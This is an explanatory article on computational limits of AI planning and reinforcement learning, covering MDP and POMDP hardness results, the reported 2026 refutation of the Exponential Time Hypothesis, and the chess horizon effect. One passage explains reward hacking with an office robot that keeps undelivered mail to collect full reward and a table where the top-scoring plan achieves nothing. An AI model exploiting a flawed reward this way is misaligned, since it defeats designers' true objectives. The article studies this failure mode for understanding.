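# How AI planners and reward maximisers fail when the exact optimum cannot be computed

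## What does it mean for an optimum to be out of reach?

A planner chooses what to do by comparing the predicted consequences of its options. A reward maximiser is an agent that selects, or is trained to select, the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. In principle, each has a best option, called the optimum. In practice, there are often far too many options to compare one by one, and for some problems nobody has found a shortcut that always works. The agent then acts on the best option it has found when its search budget, the computation it can use before it must act, runs out.

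### A robot that fetches the mail

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), a survey of the field, uses the running example of an office robot that brings one person mail and coffee and tidies a lab. A state describes the whole situation at one moment: which of five places the robot is in, which of five levels of tidiness the lab has reached, and the answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether mail is waiting. That makes 400 states. Actions move the system from one state to another, usually with some chance involved. An attempt to move to the next room might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was.

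A reward is a number attached to a state, and the value of a whole history is the sum of the rewards along it minus the costs of the actions. A policy is a rule that gives the robot an action for whatever it has observed so far. Since chance plays a part, the robot has to compare policies by their expected value:

EV(π) = Σ V(h) × Pr(h | π)

Here π is the policy, the sum runs over every possible history h, V(h) is the value of that history, and Pr(h | π) is its probability if the robot follows π. The optimal policy has the largest EV. For jobs that never end, modellers usually shrink each reward by a constant factor for every step of delay, which keeps the sum finite.

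States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means the present state is assumed to contain everything about the past that helps to predict the next state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops the basic version's assumption that the robot always knows which state it is in. In the survey's example, the robot can check for mail only from the mailroom, and even there its sensor misses waiting mail 8% of the time and detects mail 5% of the time when there is none. The robot therefore has to act on probabilities. If it starts with a 50% estimate that there is mail, a positive reading should raise that to about 95%.

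Boutilier and colleagues also work through a simplified version by hand. Each step with no coffee request outstanding earns 3, and each step with no mail waiting earns 1. Delivering mail always works, while delivering coffee works 30% of the time. The robot starts with both errands undone and holding nothing. With two actions left, fetching the mail is worth 1 and fetching the coffee 0.9, so it should fetch the mail. With three actions left, fetching the coffee is worth 2.43 and fetching the mail 2.0, because the robot can now try to deliver the coffee twice. A robot that had three actions left but looked only two ahead would wrongly fetch the mail.

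### Why the options multiply

A delivery robot looking for the shortest round of 20 stops has 20 choices for the first stop, 19 for the second, and so on, which gives 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10^18. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 77 years, and one more stop would multiply that time by 21. Real vans make many more stops. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of 6,112 Amazon delivery routes that average 148 stops, and 148! has 259 digits.

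A huge number of options does not by itself make a problem hard, though. Suppose the robot has visited some set of stops and is standing at the last of them. Only the shortest route through those stops to its current position can be part of the best round, so it can forget all the others. This method, a form of dynamic programming, takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n stops. For 15 stops, according to Hackaday's *Taking A Crack At The Traveling Salesman Problem* (2020), that means 7,372,800 steps instead of 1.3 trillion orders to check. For 20 stops it takes about 420 million steps, which a laptop can easily handle. For 148 stops it takes around 8 × 10^48, which is too many to be practical.

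The office robot is another example of this. With seven actions available in each of 400 states, it has about 10^338 policies that depend only on the current state. Standard methods still find the best one quickly, because the computation they need grows with the number of states, not the number of policies. But each yes-or-no fact added to the description doubles the number of states.

### Classes of difficulty

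Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows as the input gets longer. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of the input's length, such as n³. NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence checkable in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip of at most 50 kilometres through these stops?" is in NP, since anyone given such a trip can add up the distances.

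A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and probably much more, and planning from a compact list of facts and actions can be as hard as any problem in it. A problem is undecidable if no method can answer every case correctly, even with unlimited time. Some POMDP planning problems over an unlimited future are undecidable.

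Proving that an answer is the best possible can be much harder than checking how good it is. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest tour through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a route of length 855,597, which anyone with the data could confirm. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528. It took them until May 2004 to close the remaining gap of 69 units, less than a hundredth of one percent, and prove that Helsgaun's route was the shortest. The whole computation took about 85 years of processor time.

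Whether P equals NP remains an open question, so "NP-hard" means "no fast method unless every problem in NP has one", which is weaker than "no fast method". Theorists often relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of setting on-off switches so that every condition on a list is met. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the hypothesis that its AI had produced, and within the week the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, was calling it a refutation too. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported that the proof-checking software Lean verified a version with a slightly weaker time bound, still enough for the refutation, and that the new algorithm is not polynomial. The gap between "faster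 than exponential" and "polynomial" can be wide. Eurasia Review illustrates it with 2 to the power √n, though this is not the new algorithms' bound. At n = 100 that is 1,024, and at n = 10,000 it is about 10^30.

### Hard in the worst case

All these classes describe worst cases. A proof of worst-case hardness rules out a fast method that solves every instance of a problem, but it doesn't establish how hard the instances people meet in practice are. In their survey of hardness results, Boutilier and colleagues note that such results show how badly an algorithm can do on an "arbitrarily unfortunate" instance. They think it is more interesting to ask what works on the instances that typically arise.

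A travelling salesman problem can be solved exactly even when it has far too many tours to check one by one. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents a route and a proof that no other order of stops has a shorter estimated walking time. The number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The team used one program to find very good tours and another to prove a lower bound on the walking time of any tour. The second program first solves an easier problem, in which the traveller may split at a fork and send half of himself down each branch. The best solution to this problem can't take longer than the shortest real tour, so its time is a lower bound. The program then adds restrictions that every real tour obeys, which raises the bound until it equals the time of the best tour found.

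The same page quotes a Washington Post claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is about right for a machine that tries every tour at a billion a second, but one that uses the dynamic programming above would be billions of times faster. In the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*, a desktop computer found an optimal walk over 383 mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds. William Cook, a member of the team, objects to the popular belief that NP-hardness means nobody can solve realistic examples exactly. He writes in *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem* that this belief leaves out nearly 70 years of mathematics.

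Success on the shortest-tour problem is evidence that worst-case theorems can be a poor guide to practice, but only weak evidence that a household robot's planning problem, with noisy sensors and people moving about, will be as manageable. The shortest-tour problem has had decades of attention from very able people, its objective is a plain sum of distances, and nothing in it is uncertain or hidden.

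An agent can also settle for less than the optimum. Always going to the nearest unvisited stop gives routes that average about 25% longer than the shortest when the stops are placed at random, but on some specially arranged maps it gives the longest possible route. Other methods have an approximation guarantee, a proof that the result is always within a stated margin of the optimum. A method that Christofides and Serdyukov found independently in 1976 never returns a route more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest, provided that a detour through a third stop is never shorter than going direct. Or the agent can accept any plan that is good enough, such as one that reaches the goal with at least 90% probability. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon named this satisficing.

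### Search error and evaluation error

The Korean tour is optimal for the walking times that routing software estimated. If the software has a footpath wrong, the walker loses time even though the proof is still valid. Every guarantee discussed so far likewise concerns the score, which may differ from what people want.

Delivery companies run into this daily. Wu, Song and colleagues (2022) at Amazon Web Services note that routing software minimises cost, time and distance, which do not necessarily match what drivers prefer, and that drivers often leave the planned route. According to MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams*, drivers know which roads are bad in traffic, where they can park and which stops go well together, and existing models miss much of this. Supply Chain Management Review's *Learning from route plan deviations in last mile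 delivery* reports that at one soft drinks company, three in four deliveries over a year did not follow the planned sequence. Some deviations are probably habit rather than corrections to the plan, since the same article mentions research in which drivers tend to repeat routes they already know.

Amazon responded by changing the target in a contest it ran with MIT in 2021. Teams had to predict the order in which an experienced driver would make the stops, using past routes that Amazon had graded for driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. Cook and Helsgaun won with Stephan Held, so skill at search evidently did not hurt. But the new target is also a stand-in, because it rewards resemblance to good drivers, who can be wrong.

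The true objective is what the designers want achieved, and the proxy is the score or reward that the agent receives instead. Search error is a failure to find the option that the agent would score highest. Evaluation error is a difference between an option's score and its true value.

The office robot shows how small the difference between a proxy and the objective can be. In one example, Boutilier and colleagues reward every state in which no mail is waiting *and* the robot is holding none. If a designer left out the second condition, a robot that emptied the mailbox and kept the letters would collect full reward, which researchers call reward hacking. In the table below, plan C is this strategy, and the other four plans deliver the mail with varying quality. The numbers are invented.

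| Plan | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 3 |

A planner that compares all five options makes no search error, but it picks C, which has the highest score, and achieves nothing. A planner that sees only A, B and D picks A and gets 10, the best result available, even though A scores 3 points below C. A planner that sees only D and E picks D and gets 4. D scores lower than A, and six points of true value are lost because the planner never saw A. Only the error in C's score does harm. The scores of A, B, D and E are each off by one point, but their order stays right.

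The results below show the average outcome when the planner sees a few plans chosen at random and takes the one with the highest score. The second row repeats the calculation with C's score corrected to 0.

| Plans seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value, C scored 12 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Average true value, C scored 0 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 10 |

Every extra plan considered helps once the score is repaired, but with the faulty score a second plan helps slightly and each one after that makes the result worse. So a limit on search can hurt or help, depending on what the score gets wrong and which plans the limit removes. Anyone can see which case applies in a table of five plans that lists their true values, but a real agent faces trillions of options and nobody has such a list for them.

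Two questions remain. The first is how optimisers with limited search fail, including how often they miss good plans, how often they find bad ones that score well, and what they do when the task itself is beyond them. The second is whether the theorems about computational hardness predict such failures, or show that hardness limits the harm or people's ability to notice it.

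## How hard is it to plan or maximise reward optimally?

A planning problem can go from easy to intractable depending on details that are easy to overlook, such as whether the agent sees the whole state, whether its designers list the states or describe them by facts, how many steps ahead it must plan, and what kind of policy counts as an answer. Each hardness theorem covers only the exact problem in its statement. Most also depend on an unproven assumption, such as P ≠ NP, and in October 2026 one popular assumption turned out to be false.

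### Finding the exact optimum

The easiest case is an MDP that someone can write out in full, with a table of transition probabilities for each action, such as the 400-state office robot. Standard methods find the best policy for such an MDP in polynomial time. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) cites a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that the problem is P-complete. Theorists take this as a sign that splitting the work between many processors would not speed it up much.

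The difficulty starts when a problem's description is much shorter than the list of its states. In the planning language STRIPS, a state is a set of true facts, and each action requires certain facts to hold beforehand and makes some facts true or false, with no element of chance. Tom Bylander's *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The length of the plans helps explain why. Thirty on-off facts can act as a binary counter that must pass through every setting before it reaches the goal, so the only plan has more than a billion steps. A planner can search for such a plan with little memory, because it never has to store the whole plan, but the search may take a very long time. The theorem rules out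 a fast method only if P ≠ PSPACE, which is unproved but would follow from P ≠ NP.

Adding chance makes planning harder. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk consider a planner that always sees the full state and wants to reach a goal with at least a given probability. For domains described by facts, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXP-complete. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in the input size. It is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time method exists for this problem, even if P equals NP. If the plan may take only polynomially many steps, the problem drops to PSPACE-complete.

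Littman and colleagues then consider a much simpler kind of plan, a fixed list of actions that is short enough to write down. Even deciding whether a given list succeeds with high enough probability is complete for PP, a class of problems that involve counting how many of the possible chance outcomes end well. A planner with a perfect model can therefore be unable to calculate exactly how likely its plans are to succeed. But it can estimate the probability to within a percentage point or two by simulating a plan a few thousand times, so the hardness matters mainly when success is very rare or two plans are almost equally likely to succeed.

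Hidden states cause a different problem, because the best action can depend on everything the agent has observed so far. After 30 steps, a robot that gets one of two sensor readings at each step could have seen any of 2^30 sequences, more than a billion, and its policy needs an action for each. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, even when the designers list every state in a table. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, point out that the 1987 paper also has a consequence for the size of policies. Unless two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal, some optimal policies have no description of polynomial size, so an agent could not store them even if it were given them.

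Planning in a POMDP that runs forever can be undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always tell whether some policy reaches a given value. Discounting future rewards doesn't make that question decidable, but it does let a planner get within any chosen margin of the best value. Discounted rewards far enough in the future hardly count, so the planner can ignore everything beyond some distant step.

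AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is designed to act without knowing what kind of environment it is in. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over all of them. No program can do this exactly, because the weights depend on which programs ever produce an output, and no algorithm can determine that in general. Jan Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can keep revising its answer and be certain to settle eventually on AIXI's action. Such a program does exist if the agent may fall short of the best expected reward by a small fixed amount, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Allowing this shortfall helps because two actions can be so close in value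 that no finite calculation separates them, and an agent that accepts a small loss may pick either.

### Settling for nearly optimal

Lusena and colleagues show that fast methods mostly cannot guarantee even a near-optimal policy for POMDPs. They call a fast method an ε-approximation if it always returns a policy worth at least 1 − ε times the best one. For policies without memory, which choose an action from the current observation alone, they prove that an ε-approximation exists for a finite number of steps only if P = NP. This holds for every ε below 1, so unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even 1% of the best value for such policies.

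The proof turns a 3-SAT puzzle, in which each condition mentions three of the on-off switches, into a POMDP. The agent works through the list of conditions:

1. It arrives at a switch in the current condition. It can see which switch this is, but not which condition it is working on.
2. It chooses "on" or "off". If this choice meets the condition, it goes on to the next condition. Otherwise it goes to the next switch in the same condition.
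3. If all three choices fail, the run ends with a reward of 1. If the agent gets through the whole list, it receives a bigger prize.

An agent without memory has to make the same choice every time it sees the same switch, so its policy is one fixed setting of all the switches. Suppose the prize for solving the puzzle is 20, and a fast method always finds a policy worth at least a tenth of the best one. If the puzzle has a solution, the best policy is worth 20, so the method must return one worth at least 2. Since every policy is worth either 1 or 20, the one it returns must be worth 20, which means it solves the puzzle. The same argument works for a weaker guarantee if the prize is larger.

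A variant of this argument shows that a fast method for finding a memoryless policy whose value is at least the average over all memoryless policies would also imply P = NP. Picking a policy at random gives the average value in expectation, but a few excellent policies can raise the average so much that nearly every random pick falls below it.

Lusena and colleagues prove that even when policies may use the whole history, a polynomial-time method can approximate the best achievable value only if P = PSPACE. Approximation is also hard for an agent that sees everything if its designers describe the MDP by facts. Finding a policy within a fixed distance of the optimum is then EXP-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time method without any unproved assumption.

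These are worst-case theorems. The same paper stresses that fast methods will come close to the optimum on many POMDPs, and it advises developers to test their algorithms by experiment rather than seek both speed and a guarantee. The construction also gives the agent no partial credit for meeting most of the conditions, whereas many real tasks give some sign of progress. It seems risky to infer from the theorem how badly a household robot would plan.

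### Conditions that make planning easier

Positive results show which features of a problem make planning hard. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng (2002) described a planner whose running time does not depend on the number of states. It needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and a reward. From the current state, the planner simulates each action several times, then does the same from every state it has reached, down to a fixed depth. It then works backwards, valuing each action at its reward plus the average value of the sampled next states, and each state at the value of its best action. With enough samples, the resulting behaviour is provably close to optimal.

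The number of simulator calls grows exponentially with the horizon, which is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. With k actions, C samples of each and a horizon of H, the planner makes about (kC)^H calls. The office robot has seven actions. Even with ten samples of each, far fewer than the proof requires, looking five steps ahead takes 1.7 billion calls, and looking ten steps ahead takes about 3 × 10^18. Patient agents need long horizons. If a reward loses 1% of its value for every step of delay, it still has about 1% of its original value after 458 steps. Kearns and colleagues also proved that any planner that learns about the world only through such a simulator needs at least about 2^H calls in the worst case. This bound counts simulator calls, so it does not depend on P ≠ NP or any similar assumption.

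For POMDPs, Golowich and colleagues looked at the instances in the old hardness proofs and noticed that in some of them the agent observes nothing about the hidden state at all. They asked what happens if observations are always at least somewhat informative. A belief is the agent's probability distribution over hidden states. Writing O(b) for the distribution of observations that belief b predicts, a POMDP is γ-observable if, at each step and for any two beliefs b and b′,

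‖O(b) − O(b′)‖ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖

where the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences in probability. Take a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise. The random half is the same for both beliefs and cancels out, which leaves half the original difference, so γ = 1/2.

As a result, a planner can ignore all but the recent history and lose little. Suppose one observer starts with the correct belief and another treats all S states as equally likely. If both see the same observations and actions, the expected difference between their beliefs after t steps is at most (1 − γ⁴)^t × S, which shrinks exponentially as t grows. An algorithm that plans this way runs in quasipolynomial time, roughly n to the power of log n. For n = 1,000 that is about 10^30, compared with about 10^301 for 2^n.

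This result would not help the office robot much. Even if γ were 1/2, the bound for 400 states would need 129 steps to fall below 0.1, and the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length. Also, outside the mailroom "mail waiting" and "no mail waiting" lead to the same observations, so no positive γ satisfies the definition. The result does show that hidden information alone does not force exponential planning time, and that the difficulty arises when the agent's sensors cannot tell some of its beliefs apart.

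### Learning from reward

The planners above have a model of the world or a simulator. A reinforcement learner instead has to find good behaviour by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. It cannot try everything when the number of states is huge, so it needs some structure that lets it generalise.

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a type of problem that looks easy. Each state, and each combination of a state and an action, has a list of d numbers, called features, that the learner knows. The highest total reward obtainable from there is a weighted sum of those features, and the learner has to find the weights. In ordinary statistics this is linear regression, which is easy. Earlier work had shown that a polynomial number of samples gives the learner enough information here too.

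The 2022 paper proves that the learner may still be unable to use this information. Unless NP = RP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d can reliably find a policy within 1/4 of the best value, even when there are only two actions and their effects are not random. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve using random choices, where the algorithm may sometimes miss a "yes" but never reports a false one.

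Once again the proof hides a 3-SAT puzzle in the environment, this time one with at most one solution. A state is a setting of all the switches. The environment shows the learner a condition that the current setting breaks, and the learner flips one of the three switches in it. The solution meets this condition, so it must differ from the current setting in at least one of the three switches, and flipping that one brings the learner closer. Reaching the solution pays well. A learner that runs out of time first gets a reward with a tiny probability, and this probability is what makes the values fit the weighted-sum form. A polynomial-time learner almost always sees zero there and learns nothing from it. Its only way to a good policy is to solve the puzzle. (The proof also needs a theorem by Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, which uses random choices to turn any 3-SAT puzzle into puzzles with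 at most one solution. This is why RP appears in the assumption.)

The problem's difficulty depends on the noise in the rewards. According to Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, an algorithm from 2013 would solve the problem in a number of steps proportional to d times the horizon if the rewards were deterministic.

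Even with polynomial time ruled out, a method could still be far faster than exponential. A second theorem in the 2022 paper excludes running times up to d^O(log d / log log d) under randomised ETH, which assumes that even algorithms that make random choices need exponential time for 3-SAT. The same argument could not exclude much longer running times, because a learner that played long enough would start to see the small rewards and could learn from them. The 2023 paper redesigned the game in rounds, so that the rewards for running out of time become exponentially rare. Under randomised ETH, this rules out any method whose running time is exponential in only about the fourth root of d or of the horizon H, whichever is smaller. The best known algorithms take time exponential in d or √H, whichever is smaller.

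*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies similar questions for language models. The learner starts from a base model, already trained on a large body of text, and looks for high-reward responses, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The paper measures the base model's coverage by comparing how likely each response is under the best policy, given this penalty, and under the base model. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of these two probabilities over all prompts and responses. For example, if the best policy gives an excellent proof half the time and the base model gives it once in a million tries, the ratio for that proof is 500,000.

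A learner provably has to draw a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient, up to a ceiling that depends on β and the number of features. The only alternative is to query the reward of a fixed fraction of all possible responses, which is infeasible when the responses are long texts. Intuitively, one good response is hidden among a vast number of poor ones, and the learner can either sample from the base model until it turns up or search blindly through the possible weights. In this setting, search error depends mostly on how likely the base model already is to produce a good response.

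They also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit. It draws many responses from the base model and queries the reward only when a response is different enough from those it has already rated. This keeps the number of reward queries low even when the coverage is poor. Other learners explore only by sampling from the models they are training, without this filtering. A further theorem shows that, under randomised ETH, no such learner can both use few reward queries and run in polynomial time, even if the running time is allowed to grow with the same ceiling as before.

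### What changed in October 2026

In its original form, ETH holds that there is some constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n switches in 2^(cn) steps. The algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic do better than this for every c. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant left out, the factor is about 0.97 for a million switches, 0.66 for 2^100 switches and 0.13 for 2^10,000. The randomised version of ETH is also false, because a deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomised one.

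Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT who had long doubted ETH in public, felt vindicated. Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis with Russell Impagliazzo, was surprised. He told AFP, in an interview that appeared as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that the research built around it would not simply disappear. How much of it survives depends on what each theorem assumed:

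| Result | Assumption | Source | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fast method guarantees a fixed share of the optimum for memoryless POMDP policies | P ≠ NP | Lusena and colleagues | Keeps its support |
| No polynomial-time method for linear reinforcement learning | NP ≠ RP | Kane and colleagues, 2022 | Keeps its support |
| No method in time d^O(log d / log log d) for the same problem | Randomised ETH | Kane and colleagues, 2022 | Loses its support |
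| Exponential time needed for the same problem | Randomised ETH | Kane and colleagues, 2023 | Loses its support |
| No polynomial-time planning in observable POMDPs | ETH | Golowich and colleagues | Loses its support |
| Exploring only through the models in training is too slow | Randomised ETH | Foster and colleagues | Loses its support |
| The number of samples must grow with the coverage coefficient | None | Foster and colleagues | Still proved |

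The two papers on linear reinforcement learning each prove that if you could learn quickly, you could solve 3-SAT quickly. That conditional statement is still correct, but the reason to reject its conclusion is gone. The new algorithms do not provide a faster learner, because the proofs turn 3-SAT puzzles into learning problems and not the other way round. Linear reinforcement learning may well need exponential time, but the 2023 theorem as stated no longer gives grounds for thinking so. The claim that it cannot be done in polynomial time is as secure as before, since P versus NP is still open and nobody has shown that NP = RP.

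The results on observable POMDPs and on exploration have changed in a similar way. The quasipolynomial planner of Golowich and colleagues still works, but their argument that it cannot be sped up to polynomial time is no longer supported. Neither is their warning about a weaker condition, which requires any two states, but not any two beliefs, to look different to the sensors. For language models, the filtering algorithm's guarantee still holds, but the proof that simpler training methods cannot match it no longer does.

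### A replacement for ETH

Brunner and colleagues propose to fall back on an older assumption, now called the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990. SH concerns a version of 3-SAT in which a condition may mention any number of switches. It holds that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves all such problems of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) steps, so the power of L in the exponent cannot be lowered below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with SH because they divide n by something that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

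After the refutation, several researchers suggested a "Weak ETH", which makes the same claim about 3-SAT with n switches, that no algorithm solves it in only O(2^(n^(1−ε))) steps. Brunner and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses are equivalent. In one half of the proof, they use extra switches to break long conditions into short ones, which makes the problem only a constant factor larger. In the other half, they split each 3-SAT problem that has far more conditions than switches into many sparser problems and solve those separately. They choose how sparse to make these problems so that both their number and the time for each stay low enough to preserve a saving in the power.

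Many results that relied on ETH also hold under SH, with a slightly weaker exponent. For finding the shortest round trip through n points in the plane, ETH rules out any method that takes 2^o(√n) steps, and SH rules out 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)) for every ε > 0. SH does not rule out smaller savings. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, notes that it rules out an exponent like s^0.99, where s is the number of switches plus conditions, but not s/log s. Molter recovers some of the finer bounds from a different assumption about how hard it is to find k points in a network that are all connected to one another. These problems are mostly about graphs, and none is a reinforcement-learning problem.

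This limit matters for the 2022 bound on linear reinforcement learning. The bound's proof shows that a learner running in time d^O(log d / log log d) would solve 3-SAT puzzles with v variables and at most one solution in 2^O(v/log v) steps. Such a learner would still be a surprise, because it would beat the new algorithms. But SH allows exponents like v/log v, so replacing randomised ETH with SH is not enough to repair the proof.

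No SH version of the 2023 exponential bound appears to have come out by early December 2026. Brunner and colleagues list old and new bounds for 19 groups of problems, none of them in reinforcement learning. They also give a general theorem for converting ETH results, including a version for randomised algorithms. The theorem covers proofs that turn a puzzle into one complete instance of the target problem. The reinforcement-learning proofs instead let a learner interact with a simulated environment whose rewards are random, so it is not obvious that the theorem applies.

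### How much faster are the new algorithms?

The new algorithms are no faster than older methods at any size that could occur in practice, because the factor in the exponent shrinks too slowly and the hidden constants are too large. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that, for general 3-SAT, a problem would need 2^(8.6 billion) switches before even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm beat the best older methods.

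Better engineering alone would not close this gap. Anthropic's algorithm rewrites the puzzle as a network of tables, arranges them in a grid and repeatedly merges them by rows and columns. Majdoddin proves a limit on all algorithms that work on such grids and concludes that none gains anything on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 switches. That number has more than 1,800 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The calculation uses only the main term of the running time and assumes Anthropic's way of turning 3-SAT into a network. The limit does not cover OpenAI's algorithm, which works differently, but with fewer than about 2^(10.9 billion) switches, the main version in its paper amounts to trying every setting.

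In theory, the speed-up extends well beyond 3-SAT. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, prove that if a machine could solve a problem in t steps by always guessing right, an ordinary algorithm can solve it without guessing in 2^O(t/√log t) steps. This settles a conjecture by Richard Lipton. Finding a good memoryless policy for a POMDP is such a problem, since one can guess a policy and then check its value.

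But for that problem, the theorem gives no advantage over trying every policy. A policy for n observations and a handful of actions takes only a few bits per observation, so there are about 2^O(n) policies to try. Checking one requires reading the transition tables, which can have n² or more entries per action. The number of steps t is then at least n², and the theorem's time bound of 2^(n²/√log n) is far larger than 2^O(n).

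## How do planners fail when the goal is right but the search is cut short?

Chess and Go are useful for studying limited search because nobody disputes the goal. The rules settle who has won, so a program that could follow every line of play to the end would need no other score. Real programs stop long before the end and estimate who is winning. This costs them twice, since they miss moves whose merits only show later, and they depend on estimates that can be wrong. A wrong estimate is an evaluation error, even though the program's final goal is exactly what its designers want. (Searching harder against a score that leaves out part of the goal is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

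### Two ways to look ahead

The older method is minimax search with a depth limit. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) describes the general recipe, which for a two-player game works like this:

1. The program builds a tree of the positions that the players can reach within a fixed number of moves.
2. It scores each position at the edge of the tree with a quick evaluation, such as a count of the pieces.
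3. It works backwards. Where it is the program's turn, a position gets the highest score among the positions that can follow. Where it is the opponent's turn, it gets the lowest.
4. It plays the move with the highest score.

Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +5 and −9, and another allows replies that lead to +1 and +2. Minimax values the moves at −9 and +1 and plays the safer one. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking ahead three moves by each player means scoring 729 million positions. Alpha–beta pruning reaches the same result but skips moves that the search has already shown to be worse than an alternative, which at best cuts the number to tens of thousands.

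Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of positions one at a time and mostly explores moves that look promising. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) breaks each round into three steps. The program first follows moves down the existing tree until it reaches a new position. It then estimates that position's value by playing random moves to the end of the game, applying a handwritten formula or running a neural network. Finally, it uses the estimate to update the running average of every position along the path. When the program reaches its search limit, it plays the move with the highest average.

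The most common version, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), decides which move to follow with a formula called UCB1. At each position it picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × √(log n / n(a))

Here Q(a) is the move's average so far, n is the number of visits to the current position, n(a) is the number of visits to the position after move a, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side. Suppose that after 100 visits one move has an average of 0.6 from 80 tries and another has an average of 0.5 from 20. With c = 0.4, they score 0.696 and 0.692, so the program tries the first move again. With c = 1, they score 0.84 and 0.98, so it tries the less explored move.

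Given unlimited time, UCT's averages converge to the values that a complete minimax search would find. In the worst case, convergence takes longer than exponential time in the depth of the tree.

### The horizon effect

One kind of search error is missing a good move because its payoff lies beyond the search depth. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives a winning combination that starts with a queen sacrifice and takes 19 half-moves to reach checkmate. The best programs of the time searched about five half-moves ahead, so their search would reach the loss of the queen but not the checkmate.

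Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess, described a stranger failure, which he called the horizon effect. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) attributes it to an interaction between the evaluation and the rules for ending the search. In his best-known example, Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. According to ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, any human player can see immediately that the bishop is lost. A program that looks three half-moves ahead handles the position as follows.

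If White retreats the bishop at once, Black advances a pawn and traps it. This fits within the search limit of three half-moves, so the program sees the loss and looks for something better. It then tries pushing a pawn to attack a black knight. Black takes the pawn and White retreats the bishop, which uses up the three half-moves, so the search stops just before Black's trapping move. No capture wins the bishop in that final position, so the evaluation counts it as safe, and White gives away a pawn for nothing. On the next turn the bishop is still in danger, and the program may give up a rook for a bishop to push the loss past the search limit again. Berliner had seen programs do this five or six times in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

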